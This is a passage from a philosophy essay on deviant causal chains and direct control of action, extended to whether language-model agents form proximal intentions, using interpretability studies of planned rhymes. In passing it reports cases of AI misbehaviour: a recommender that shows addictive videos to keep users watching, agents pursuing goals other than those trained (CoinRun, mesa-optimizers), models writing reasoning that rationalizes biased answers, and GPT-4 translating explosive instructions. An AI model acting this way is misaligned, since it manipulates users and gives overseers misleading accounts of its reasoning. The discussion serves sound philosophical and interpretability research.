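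The objection is stronger if John has practised kneeling all week and his stress sets off the practised motor program, which then guides him down in the normal way. The motor representation now helps cause the movement. But if stress would have set it off whatever he had intended, he has no more control over whether he kneels than the climber had over his hand. The fault is now in the link between intention and motor representation, rather than the link between intention and movement. Chen is therefore right that adding motor representations doesn't solve the problem by itself. It does narrow the problem, since an account of how an intention properly selects a motor representation would explain what goes wrong in this case too.

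Chen would rather give up the causal theory and say, following Wu, that intentions bias actions instead of causing them. This does not seem to help, because an intention that makes one movement more likely than another is still one of that movement's causes, and Mylopoulos and Pacherie accept biasing within a causal theory. Stress might also bias the action, and then the same problem would arise again.

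### Habits and if-then plans

A person can also set up a controlling state on purpose, so that she won't have to decide again later. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studies what he calls implementation intentions, plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that". Bridewell's example is a dieter who resolves that when he orders dinner at a restaurant, he will skip dessert. He may forget the resolution all day, but opening the menu can remind him of it.

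If the menu reminds him and he then decides to skip dessert, his plan has led to an intention to act now, just as the woman's breakfast plan did. But Gollwitzer thinks that if-then plans often work by handing control to the cue, which triggers the behaviour automatically. According to Mylopoulos and Pacherie, ample evidence shows that such plans make people more likely to reach their goals than simply intending to reach them. They also warn that the expected cue may never appear, or may trigger the behaviour when unforeseen circumstances make it a bad idea.

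Suppose a woman plans to switch off her phone if it rings at dinner. It rings, and her hand goes to the switch before she has formed any new intention. The plan is her own and represents switching off the phone as to be done, so it qualifies as a controlling state more clearly than Greg's habit does. She may still be able to adjust the movement, stopping her hand if she sees that the hospital is calling, but the movement may be over before she has read the name.

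The outcome is less certain if she drops the plan, for example by deciding before dinner that she wants to take calls after all. If the plan was only a conditional intention, it should disappear when she changes her mind, but if it has set up an automatic link between the ringing and her hand, that link could remain. Evidence that if-then plans help people reach their goals doesn't settle this, because it concerns people who have not dropped their goals.

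A trained habit is more clearly independent of the intention behind it. Suppose a Frenchman moves to London and trains himself to look right before he crosses the road. When he moves back to France, he drops the intention, but he still looks right for weeks. He can change the habit by retraining himself, but not simply by changing his mind.

Skilled performers face the same difficulty. Keestra (2014), in *Sculpting the space of actions*, imagines an experienced opera singer who flies in for one performance of *Don Giovanni* under an unconventional director. His trained movements normally spare him countless decisions on stage, but some of them are wrong for this production. He studies the set design and stage directions, forms intentions to do some things and avoid others, and rehearses the crucial scenes. Keestra argues that such intentions can limit which routines the singer's surroundings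 trigger. They need preparation to do so, which suggests that an intention has less control over an established habit than over a motor representation it has just activated.

In the London case, the habit is also a means. The man trained himself in new habits to change how he would move, and he thought of the training as his way of doing that. Through the training, he controls each later turn of his head only indirectly, much as Ananya controls her leg by setting her remote control. But under Mele's condition, he lacks direct control only if he has no other way of controlling the movement. If he can stop his head as it turns, or let it turn because that suits him, he also controls it directly, whatever he intended when he trained himself. If the turn is too quick for that and the habit runs regardless of what he now intends, he controls it only indirectly, even though the habit is his own.

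## Who controls the action when the intention works through a second agent or a device?

In a case that the philosopher Christopher Peacocke published in 1979, the state that controls a person's movement belongs to somebody else, unlike a habit or a motor representation, which belongs to the person who moves. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from her brain and decides to carry it out. He stimulates the nerves that lead to her muscles, and her body does exactly what she intended. If she intends to raise her left arm, he makes it rise, and if she had intended to scratch her ear instead, he would have made her scratch it.

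The patient passes the sensitivity test that Davidson's climber fails, since a different intention would have led to a different movement. Peacocke still denied that she acts, because he thought a person must originate her own actions, and many philosophers share his verdict. Once the patient has formed her intention, what happens to her arm seems to be up to the neurophysiologist.

John Bishop calls a causal route from an agent's intention to her movement heteromesial when it runs through the intentional action of a second agent. He says that in cases like Peacocke's the first agent has at best indirect control over her body. Under Mele's condition, though, the patient would control her arm indirectly only if she did so by controlling the neurophysiologist. She may not know that he is there, so she isn't using him as a means. It is unclear whether she controls her arm at all, but if she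 does, Mele's condition allows that control to be direct.

### Which second agents should a theory exclude?

Peacocke added to his theory the condition that the causal chain "should not run through the intentions of another person". Brand also ruled out any chain that runs through a second agent. Bishop thought this went too far, and gave the example of an assistant whose job is to hold the wires that connect some of a patient's nerves. When the patient decides to wave, signals pass along the wires and her hand waves. The movement depends on what the assistant is intentionally doing, but it is hard to deny that the patient waves. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* uses this example to argue that Peacocke's condition is arbitrary. Causal theorists let the chain run through nerves and wires, so they need to explain what goes wrong when it runs through a person.

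One explanation is that a person can choose otherwise. Bishop says that how the patient's body moves is wholly up to the neurophysiologist, even if he adopts a general policy of matching her intentions. But the assistant can choose otherwise too, by dropping the wires, although he can't make the patient salute instead of waving. A theory that excludes the neurophysiologist's case and admits the assistant's therefore has to distinguish the power to block a movement from the power to select one.

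Even the power to select gives strange results if the patient's control depends entirely on whether the neurophysiologist has it. Suppose someone hypnotizes him so that he can't help carrying out whatever the patient intends. He still acts on his own intentions, but he can no longer choose a different movement. On this view, the hypnosis would give the patient back control of her arm. That isn't absurd, because he now works much like a relay, but it makes her control depend on a fact about his psychology that makes no difference to what her arm does.

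A third option is to accept that Peacocke's patient acts, provided the relay is reliable. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* mentions this option but sets it aside because strong intuitions oppose it. Shepherd's conditions make it more attractive. Peacocke's neurophysiologist decides to help on one particular occasion, and if he does so on a whim, the patient's success is a fluke. If he had instead relayed her intentions faithfully for ten years, her success would not be due to luck, and she could plan her life around his help. But a servant who reliably brings his employer tea whenever she wants it is still the one carrying the tray, so reliability alone doesn't show whose control it is.

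The proximality condition handles this pair of cases better than it handled the man whose strong intentions all open his hand. If an action starts when the brain sends motor signals, the assistant acts after the patient's action has started. The neurophysiologist acts before it starts, because he produces the signals himself. Immediacy can therefore explain why the assistant seems harmless and the neurophysiologist doesn't, which sensitivity can't. Whether this explanation is right depends on what we say about a machine that does the neurophysiologist's job.

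### Norm and the Martians

Mele uses a similar case against philosophers who explain action without mental causes, such as Scott Sehon. Sehon holds that behaviour is an action to the extent that it makes sense in light of the agent's goals. On his account, if a goal had required different behaviour, the agent would, other things being equal, have behaved differently. He denies that explanations in terms of goals are causal.

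The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Sehon's *Free Will and Action Explanation* describes a case in which Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind and find that he intends to climb. They paralyse him and send electrical jolts to his muscles so that his body climbs the ladder. If they detect any sign that Norm is about to change his mind, they stop intervening and he returns to normal. His climbing fits his goals perfectly, so Sehon's account seems to count it as his action. But the Martians are moving him, and Mele concludes that he isn't acting.

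Norm's intention causes the climb, because the Martians read it and act on it. A simple causal theory therefore also makes the climb Norm's action. A causal theorist will say that the intention isn't moving Norm's limbs in the right way, but Mele needs something like the proximality condition to avoid counting the climb as Norm's action.

Sehon accepts that Norm acts. If Norm had intended to shoot someone and the Martians had squeezed his finger on the trigger, Sehon thinks we would hold Norm fully responsible, and he takes this as evidence that squeezing the trigger was Norm's action. The reviewer answers that we would hold Norm responsible for squeezing the trigger only if we already believed that he had done it. We might also blame Norm for intending to kill but not for the shot, so our readiness to blame him doesn't show who squeezed the trigger.

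In the reviewer's variation, the Martians take over before Norm has any desire to climb. Sehon grants that Norm then isn't acting. He says his account agrees, because Norm would be amazed to find himself on a ladder, which shows that climbing wasn't his goal. In a further version, Norm wants to climb but hasn't yet formed the intention when the Martians take over. Sehon apparently has to say that Norm does act in this case. The reviewer is right to find it puzzling that a mere desire could make this difference, since the desire need play no part in getting Norm up the ladder.

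Di Nucci also rejects the causal theory, but he can agree with Mele that a person whose body someone else has taken over isn't acting. In a famous case of Frankfurt's, Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and if Jones is about to decide against it, Black will manipulate Jones's brain and nerves to make him do it. *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* argues that if Black did this, the killing would be Black's action if it was anyone's. Treating Jones as the agent would be like blaming a policeman's baton, because Jones couldn't prevent, adjust or stop what his body was doing and so would have no guidance over it.

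If the same is true of Norm, Mele's example counts against Sehon's account but not against every account that does without mental causes. Di Nucci can say that Norm lacks guidance without appealing to the causes of his movement. He makes a similar point with an invisible superhero who takes control of a gunman's bullet in mid-flight and steers it exactly where the gunman aimed. The victim dies as the gunman planned, but Di Nucci says the superhero did the killing.

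Norm is in a better position than Jones because the Martians will release him as soon as he begins to change his mind. In this respect he resembles Frankfurt's coasting driver, so on Frankfurt's view he may be guiding his own climb. Di Nucci could reply that Norm and the Martians both guide it, since he allows for shared guidance when the superhero stands by and the bullet needs no correction. But then guidance would no longer explain why Norm looks like a puppet.

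Norm's case is unusual because only one of the three questions about intermediate states has a clear negative answer, namely whether the controlling state is his own. His intention can still affect the climb, at least by ending it, and the Martians would stop steering him if he dropped the intention. Anyone who thinks he isn't acting must therefore rely mainly on the fact that the controlling state isn't his.

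### When the second agent is a machine

Sehon asks us to imagine Jane, whose right index finger is paralysed. Doctors put a small device in the finger that can move it in all the ways it used to move. Another device in her brain detects when she is about to move the finger and signals a computer, which then makes the finger move as she planned. Sehon thinks we would treat these movements like her other actions. He compares them with Norm's, but many people who think Norm is a puppet will feel that Jane has simply regained the use of her finger.

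The reviewer objects to this with the case of Jaya, who has a neurological disorder that keeps her from turning any intention into movement. A computer detects her intention to raise her hand and stimulates aids in her body that make it rise. It seems to the reviewer that the computer raises the hand and Jaya doesn't, and that we should therefore say the same about Jane's finger. But the fact that a computer makes Jaya's hand rise doesn't show that she isn't raising it. Muscles also make hands rise, and we don't conclude from this that people never raise their own hands.

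Real devices already do part of what Jane's does. A brain–computer interface translates brain activity into commands for a computer, which may move a cursor or a robotic arm. *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (Yashin, 2025) describes a woman paralysed in all four limbs who had 96 microelectrodes in her motor cortex. She reported that she could control a robotic arm automatically, without giving it mental commands. The first person to use a Neuralink implant said he just thought about where he wanted the cursor to go.

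If these reports are accurate, moving the arm or cursor may be a basic action for such users, even though no part of their own body moves. Steinert and colleagues classify what people do through these interfaces as non-basic. This is usually right at present, because most users can issue a command only by performing some mental task, such as imagining a movement. Their control is therefore indirect, like Ananya's control of her leg through the buttons. Yashin expects more direct control to become common, but admits that the evidence for it comes from users' own reports.

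Lawyers face a version of the same problem, because the law usually defines an action as a willed bodily movement. Steinert (2018) proposes that the law should recognize some, but not all, events that people cause through brain-computer interfaces as actions. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, in *When Thinking is Doing*, argue that the law should generally treat what people do through an interface as conventional action.

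If Jane acts and Peacocke's patient doesn't, the length of the causal route can't explain the difference, because Jane's route may well be longer. Nor can the explanation be that her intention immediately causes the first motor signal, because the computer comes between the two, as the neurophysiologist does in the patient's case. A defender of the proximality condition can respond with the widened version, which allows the immediate cause to be any controlling state of the agent, but the device's state would then have to count as Jane's own.

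In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) discusses a man who needs a reliable prosthesis, in place of damaged pathways in his brain, to make decisions. Buckareff argues that the prosthesis becomes part of the system that is the man himself, because it has no intentions and does a job that living tissue would otherwise have done. The case is different if a surgeon secretly implants a device that carries out a patient's intentions only when they suit the surgeon. Buckareff holds that the patient then isn't acting even when the device does what the patient intends, because the device is carrying out its designer's intentions by proxy.

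Yashin too thinks that the verdict depends on where we draw the boundary of the system that enables a person to act. Two interfaces might work equally well but occasionally malfunction for different reasons, both outside the user. Yashin argues that one malfunction can produce a deviant causal chain while the other doesn't. We rarely have to consider these boundaries when people use their own limbs, but with machines we risk first deciding whether the user is acting and then drawing the boundary to fit.

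### Does a manipulated person still decide?

Buckareff's main interest is in a well-known argument by Pereboom that nobody is responsible for anything if determinism is true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Pereboom describes four versions of Professor Plum, who decides to murder Ms White for selfish reasons:

1. Just before Plum starts to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes him reason more selfishly, which ensures that he will decide to kill her.
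2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him from the start to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. Strict training at home and in his community made him reason in this way.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom thinks Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either.

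Most critics who look for a relevant difference accept that Plum at least decides to kill White in the first case, but Buckareff denies it. Plum intends to make up his mind, but that intention leads to the intention to kill by way of the neuroscientists, just as the patient's intention moved her arm by way of the neurophysiologist. On Buckareff's account, an exercise of intentional agency must begin with the agent's acquiring an intention, non-accidentally and in response to reasons, and she must guide the process herself until she has carried the intention out. Plum begins to make up his mind for reasons of his own, but the neuroscientists guide what follows.

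Buckareff denies that Plum decides in the first case because the neuroscientists interfere, not because the process is determined. If their button only made Plum's decision more likely, they would still be interfering, and Buckareff would still deny that Plum decided. In the fourth case, everything is still determined, but there are no neuroscientists. Nobody else is guiding the process, so Plum guides it himself. If this is right, we can't draw any conclusions about the fourth case from the first.

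One objection is that the neurophysiologist did what his patient intended, while Plum had no intention to kill White for anyone to carry out. Buckareff replies that the two agents' intentions need not match. For example, Maria intends to donate to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist, Mary, manipulates her to ensure that she donates to some famine relief organization, not necessarily Oxfam. The causal route still runs through a second agent who guarantees the result.

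The reply is fair but incomplete, because Plum goes on to deliberate, while the patient contributes nothing after forming her intention. The button only changes how much weight Plum gives to his own interests. Di Nucci considers a similar possibility for Black, who might seize the steering wheel just long enough to make Jones take a particular exit, then let him drive on. Di Nucci rejects this as a reading of Frankfurt's case because Jones would turn back as soon as he could. Plum wouldn't reverse his decision, because the button has changed his inclinations.

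Pereboom points out that everyday events can have the same effect as the neuroscientists' button. Hearing that the home team has lost may make a person more selfish for a while, but he still acts. Buckareff answers that nobody is using the news to guarantee a particular result. But an enemy of White's who knew that a defeat would tip Plum into murder could tell him the score for that reason. This second agent would intend the result and ensure it, yet Plum would surely still decide to kill White. The neuroscientists' case must therefore differ because they bypass Plum's capacity to take in news and respond to it, and not just because they have a plan for him.

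Pereboom also imagines a machine that came into existence by chance and manipulates Plum just as the neuroscientists did. It carries out nobody's intentions, so Buckareff's point about acting by proxy doesn't apply. If Plum decides when the machine manipulates him but not when the neuroscientists do, we need to know why the origin of the manipulation matters. If he doesn't decide in either case, the problem isn't specific to cases with a second agent. Buckareff's argument is more convincing when the neuroscientists steer every step of Plum's thinking than when they push a button once.

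Even if Buckareff's objection to the first case succeeds, Pereboom could start his argument from the second. Buckareff admits this and is unsure how best to answer the cases of indirect manipulation, but he thinks the argument gets its intuitive force from the first case.

### Goals, refusal and feedback

The difference between a neurophysiologist and a prosthesis may lie in their goals. Buckareff's neuroscientists want a certain result and use Plum to get it, whereas a prosthesis has no goals. But he also says that if they had pledged always to help Plum achieve his goals, whatever their own might be, they would be like the prosthesis, and they and Plum would share responsibility for the decision. An intermediary's goals therefore disqualify it only if they could lead it to do something other than what the first agent intends. Bishop would say that a pledge still leaves the choice with whoever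 made the pledge, so the two philosophers seem to disagree here.

A power to block the patient's action limits what she can do, but it needn't take away her control of what she does do. Bishop's assistant could decide to hold the wires only while he approved of what the patient was doing. He would then have the same power as the surgeon's secret device, which works only when the patient's intentions suit the surgeon. When the assistant does hold on, it is still natural to say that the patient waves. Buckareff's verdict on the device therefore looks too strict if the device only lets some signals through and stops others. He has a better case if it generates the movement itself or could produce a different one.

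Bishop's own solution relies on feedback, the information about a person's movements that normally returns to her own brain. In Peacocke's case, the neurophysiologist gets it instead. Bishop therefore counts a movement as a basic intentional action if and only if the agent has a basic intention to make it, the intention causes the movement through a sensitive mechanism, and any feedback goes to her central mental processes "if to anyone's". The case with the assistant passes this test because he doesn't interfere with the patient's feedback.

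*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* gives two counterexamples to Bishop's condition. In the first, the neurophysiologist passes the information on to the patient's brain, just as he passes her intentions on to her nerves. The condition is met, but it is still the neurophysiologist who moves her arm. In the second, the patient follows her movements through mirrors and false images, and matches her intention only by accident. Requiring that the feedback come from the movement itself would rule out the second case but not the first.

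Bishop's condition faces a further difficulty with actions that are over too quickly for feedback to correct them, such as a snap of the fingers, because it applies only where the mechanism involves feedback. If the neurophysiologist snaps the patient's fingers for her with a single jolt, the condition doesn't rule the case out. The snap then counts as her basic action, even though he has taken over just as completely as when he raises her arm.

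Feedback also affects how people judge their own agency. Evans and colleagues, whose study Yashin describes, asked users of a brain–computer interface whether they were in control, and found that their answers depended heavily on what they saw happen. But seeing a movement go as intended doesn't show that the user controlled it, because another person could have produced it. Feedback gives the first agent a chance to notice when the intermediary has gone wrong, but she can act on what she notices only if the intermediary responds when she changes her mind, as the Martians do for Norm.

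## What could count as a proximal intention in a learned system?

Peacocke's patient, Norm and Jane all intend something, and philosophers disagree about whether they carry it out themselves. With a learned system, we first have to find the intention. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Engineers can turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that runs some of its text as commands. Suppose a user asks such an agent to free up space on her computer. The agent writes "I'll delete the duplicate photos first", then produces the command that deletes them.

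If the agent has an intention to delete the photos now, there are four obvious candidates for what it is:

- the objective that engineers used to score the network's outputs in training;
- the plan that the agent wrote out in text;
- an activation, a pattern of numbers inside the running network, that represents the coming command;
- the command itself.

Shepherd sets three requirements for a state that controlled behaviour can serve, and they are loose enough to apply to machines. The state must represent something as to be done. It must help to cause the behaviour, partly because its content sets out a way towards the goal. And it must belong to the agent, not just to a subsystem. Shepherd leaves open whether desires, urges and some emotions qualify, so a state could meet these requirements without being a human-like intention. He also notes that engineers and biologists speak of control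 in many systems that may not be agents. Finding a controlled process in a network therefore wouldn't show that the network is an agent exercising control.

A proximal intention must also be about acting now, and under the proximality condition it must be the immediate cause of the start of the action.

### The training objective and the command

The training objective had its effect in the past, when it guided changes to the network's weights. Nothing needs to calculate the score while the agent deletes photos. Similarly, a federation's scoring rules may explain why a gymnast lands with her feet together, but they aren't her intention to land. The objective also doesn't belong to the agent, since the engineers chose it.

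A system can also pursue something other than what its training rewarded. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put it elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and carried on to the end. A learned system might come to represent its own objective and search for outputs that score well on it, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. We would have to look inside the network to find that objective.

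The command has the opposite problem. It is an instruction, so it represents the deletion as something to be done in a fairly literal sense, and it causes the photos to disappear. But producing the command is the agent's action, or the nearest thing it has to a basic action, and an action can't be its own cause. The agent deletes the photos by producing the command, just as a driver starts a car by turning the key.

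There are two complications. First, a command is usually several tokens long, and the network computes each token partly from the ones before it, so the beginning of the command helps to cause the end. Second, the network normally gives every possible token a probability, and a random procedure picks one. Chance then comes between the network and its output, but Mele's case of Sol suggests that this alone doesn't rule out direct control.

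### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Ward and colleagues define intention in a way that doesn't require finding an intention inside the system. Roughly, an agent does something in order to cause an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer that action once the outcome was guaranteed anyway. Suppose a man burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour's car. He would lose his reason for starting the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but not if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

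The formal version uses a causal model containing the system's decision, the things the decision affects, and a utility, which is a number for how good the result is for the system. A setting is one way that matters outside the system's control could turn out. A system following a policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if:

1. the outcome belongs to a set Y of outcomes, each with its own range of settings, and the range for this outcome includes the present setting;
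2. there is an alternative policy π′ such that E(π) ≤ E(π′ with Y fixed), where E is expected utility and "fixed" means that, in those settings, the outcomes in Y are what they would have been under π;
3. no smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough.

Their main example is a program that recommends videos. The user is equally likely to want comedy or drama, and she watches any video that is addictive or of the kind she wants. The program's utility is 1 if she watches and 0 if she doesn't. We can add that addictive videos make her sleep badly.

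| Policy | Expected utility | If she will watch anyway | If she will sleep badly anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show addictive videos | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always show comedy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Showing comedy is worth only 0.5 because half the time the user wants drama and doesn't watch. If she were guaranteed to watch in those cases, comedy would be worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the program would have no reason to prefer addictive videos. The program therefore shows addictive videos in order to make her watch. If she were instead guaranteed to sleep badly, comedy would still be worth 0.5, so her bad sleep is only a side effect. Comparing addictive videos with always showing drama covers the cases in which she wants comedy.

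This definition assumes that the system has made a decision and identifies what the decision was for, but not which state produced it. Two systems with the same beliefs, utility and options, following the same policy, would have the same intentions even if only one of them formed a plan. For the same reason, the definition doesn't explain what went wrong when Davidson's climber lost his grip. To apply it, we would already have to know that the loosening of his hand was not a decision.

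Because a system's beliefs and utility are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test in which they guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the test agrees with the definition if the system always chooses the best available policy and changes policy only for a strictly better one. The CoinRun agent kept going to the end of the level even when researchers placed the coin in front of it, so the aim of getting the coin does not by itself explain its movement. A second agent, trained with coins in varied places, changed course in the same test.

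Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that it had intended to get him medical attention.

The test can mislead, though. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with the explosive until the user named it, or that naming it changed how much weight the model gave to avoiding harm.

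In all these tests, the researchers changed the situation but nothing inside the system. The results show that behaviour depends on whether an outcome is already secure, but they don't identify which internal state causes the behaviour, so we can't tell from them whether the cause is immediate.

### Causal control and convenient descriptions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, puts the emphasis on states. List counts a system as having free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and has causal control over its actions. It has causal control if its intentional states, such as beliefs and goals, are what make the difference to what it does. For a person, this means that two counterfactual claims are true:

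- without the mental state, she would not have performed the action;
- with that mental state in other similar circumstances, she would also have performed it.

List's example is raising an arm to vote yes in a committee. Without the intention to vote yes, the arm would have stayed down, and with it the arm would have gone up at other similar meetings too. The exact pattern of firing in the voter's brain is a worse explanation because it is too detailed, since the arm would still have gone up if a few nerve cells had fired differently. List calls the intention a control variable, meaning that changing it systematically changes the action. For an AI system, the question is whether we sometimes explain its actions better by citing what it represents and aims at than by citing the steps of its algorithm.

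These conditions are weaker than direct control. If nervousness would reliably have opened the climber's hand in similar circumstances, his intention to let go meets both conditions, even though he lost control of his hand. The conditions also allow any number of steps between the state and the action.

One objection is that talk of intentions in machines is only a convenient description. Bridewell gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People say it wants to win and places stones where it believes they will do the most good, but Bridewell says nothing in its structure corresponds to these wants and beliefs. Lee Se-dol, the champion who played against it, could predict its moves only by asking what a rational opponent would do. The description was useful to him, but Bridewell thinks such loose talk hides how little it explains.

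List replies that if we explain a system well by treating it as an agent, and especially if we can't explain it well otherwise, this is evidence that it is one. A more detailed description of its algorithm doesn't compete with this explanation, just as an account of someone's neurons doesn't show that she had no reason to vote yes. This seems right as a defence of calling some machines agents, but it is less help in finding a proximal intention. A system could be easy to explain as an agent without containing any separate state that represents its next move as to be done, and the proximality condition would then have nothing to apply to. We can find out whether a language model contains such a state only by looking at what happens between its instructions and its output.

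### Does the written plan cause the command?

The agent's written plan does well on Shepherd's first requirement, because "I'll delete the duplicate photos first" plainly represents deleting them as something to be done. The network also takes its own earlier text as input when it computes each new token, so the plan can always influence the command. But the agent might have produced the same command without writing anything first.

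There is some evidence that a language model's written reasoning can follow its conclusion rather than lead to it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers. The models often wrote reasoning that rationalized those answers. Later work found the same in newer models trained to reason. Maar and colleagues infer that such a model must be entertaining the answer before it writes the reasoning.

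The experiment shows that the bias in the prompt is a cause of the answer, but it doesn't show that the written reasoning has no effect. The bias may have produced the reasoning and the answer separately, or it may have produced the reasoning, which then helped produce the answer, as when someone talks themselves into a purchase they already wanted to make. To tell these apart, researchers would have to leave the bias in place and edit the reasoning. If the answer changed to match the edited text, the text would be a cause.

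A test that Ward and colleagues ran on GPT-4 has the same limitation. They told it to make a user say "banana", and added that the user would say this only after saying "monkey". Asked to write down its reasoning, GPT-4 wrote that it needed "monkey" first, and it hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user had said "monkey", it moved on to "banana". The behaviour matched the written plan, but nobody changed the plan to see whether the behaviour would change with it, so the test shows only a correlation between the two.

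Even if a written plan causes the command, it is probably not the immediate cause, because the network has to process the plan again to use it when computing the command's tokens. The plan is like a note a woman leaves herself as a reminder to make a phone call. When she reads the note and picks up the phone, her intention to call now comes between the note and the movement of her hand. If the agent has anything comparable to that intention, it is an activation in the network.

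### Planned words

A network's activations can contain information about its later output without influencing that output. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple program trained to predict the later output from an activation. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that if a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict the output many steps ahead, even though producing the sequence takes no planning. Successful prediction isn't enough to show that an activation affects the output, so researchers have to change the activation and see what happens.

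Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if an internal representation causes it to produce a particular word or concept later, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to lead up to that word suitably, which they call backward planning.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, which are components that each tend to respond to one idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that suppressing the "rabbit" feature made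 the line end in "habit", and suppressing the feature for the rhyme made it end in "jaguar". Maar and colleagues add that suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, giving "His hunger was a powerful habit".

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) also reports that the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" at each position in the text in turn. The change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a planned word made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

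These features are causes of the rhyme. The experiments roughly follow List's two tests, since removing the "rabbit" feature removed the word, and adding such a feature in other poems usually produced the corresponding word. But the features at the line break are not the immediate cause, because the model still has to produce the rest of the line. They are more like a distal intention to end the line with "rabbit".

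Hanna and Ameisen studied a shorter plan in Qwen-3, a family of models that anyone can download. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can produce "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The version with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights) chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. Its features for "accountant" were active before it produced the article. Switching such features off made the models worse at choosing "an". When models that had failed had these features multiplied by five, they did much better. Multiplying random features didn't help.

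The features for "accountant" therefore help cause "an". Hanna and Ameisen then asked whether they act on the output directly. They changed these features while holding all other features fixed, so that any effect had to bypass the others. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence normally passes through further features that promote the articles "a" and "an". This comes as close as any of these experiments to testing immediacy, and it suggests that the plan to say "accountant" is mainly an indirect cause of the article.

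### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Other researchers have looked for planned rhymes in models that are open to inspection, and their results conflict. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations on lines ending in one rhyme and on lines ending in another. They then added 1.5 times this difference at a single token while the model was completing a couplet. For each of 20 pairs of rhymes, they generated 1,000 couplets this way. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed as well. One model continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed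 in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan.

The researchers clearly found a cause, but it may not have been a plan. Their intervention worked consistently when they made it at the last word of the first line, and it may have changed how the model represented that word. If someone secretly altered a poet's hearing so that "wing" sounded to her like "fright", she would end her next line with "light", but only because she was mistaken about the line she had to match. The alteration needn't have changed any of her intentions. A state can represent how the last line ended without representing a rhyme as something to be produced.

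The line break is a better place to look, because it has no sound to rhyme with. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200. In the largest models from three families, the probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from activations at the line break than from the words that followed. They then used a method called patching, in which they replaced activations at the line break with ones recorded while the same model processed a line with a different rhyme.

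In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break produced the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of 100 completions. That figure comes from five pairs of prompts and has a margin of error from 48 to 78 per cent. Patching had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the probes had done well in those models too. Both kept drawing on the last word of the first line. The same kind of information at the line break was therefore a cause of the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but only correlated with it in the other two models.

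Ma and Rui also traced how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. It travels mainly through five attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word, the other rhyme appeared in 57 per cent of completions, about nine-tenths of the full effect. The information at the line break is thus an intermediate state whose causes and effects researchers can trace.

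Jacopin tried to reproduce the findings about Claude in four much smaller models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, and found no planned rhyme at the line break. In the most direct test, he replaced everything the model had computed at the line break with its computations for a second poem that differed only in its rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 new lines ended in the second poem's rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. This test used only one model and would have missed an effect smaller than about 1.4 per cent.

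At the line break, Jacopin added a feature for a new rhyme word. In one model, the word then appeared at the very beginning of the next line in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. The feature worked as an immediate push towards the next word, not as a plan for a later one. Adding such features just before the rhyme did change the rhyme, but they were normally inactive at that point. This shows that a researcher can use them to change the rhyme, but it doesn't show what normally causes the model to produce it.

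Hanna and Ameisen found mixed evidence that models plan rhymes. In their larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of couplets, even though the largest model rhymed correctly only about 60 per cent of the time without intervention. The features were therefore a cause of the final word, but there was little sign of backward planning, because the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words had. Near the end of the second line, other features caused the model to attend to the first line and copy the rhyme forward. The copied rhyme features are a better candidate for a proximal intention than the original ones because they are active where the model is about to choose the final word.

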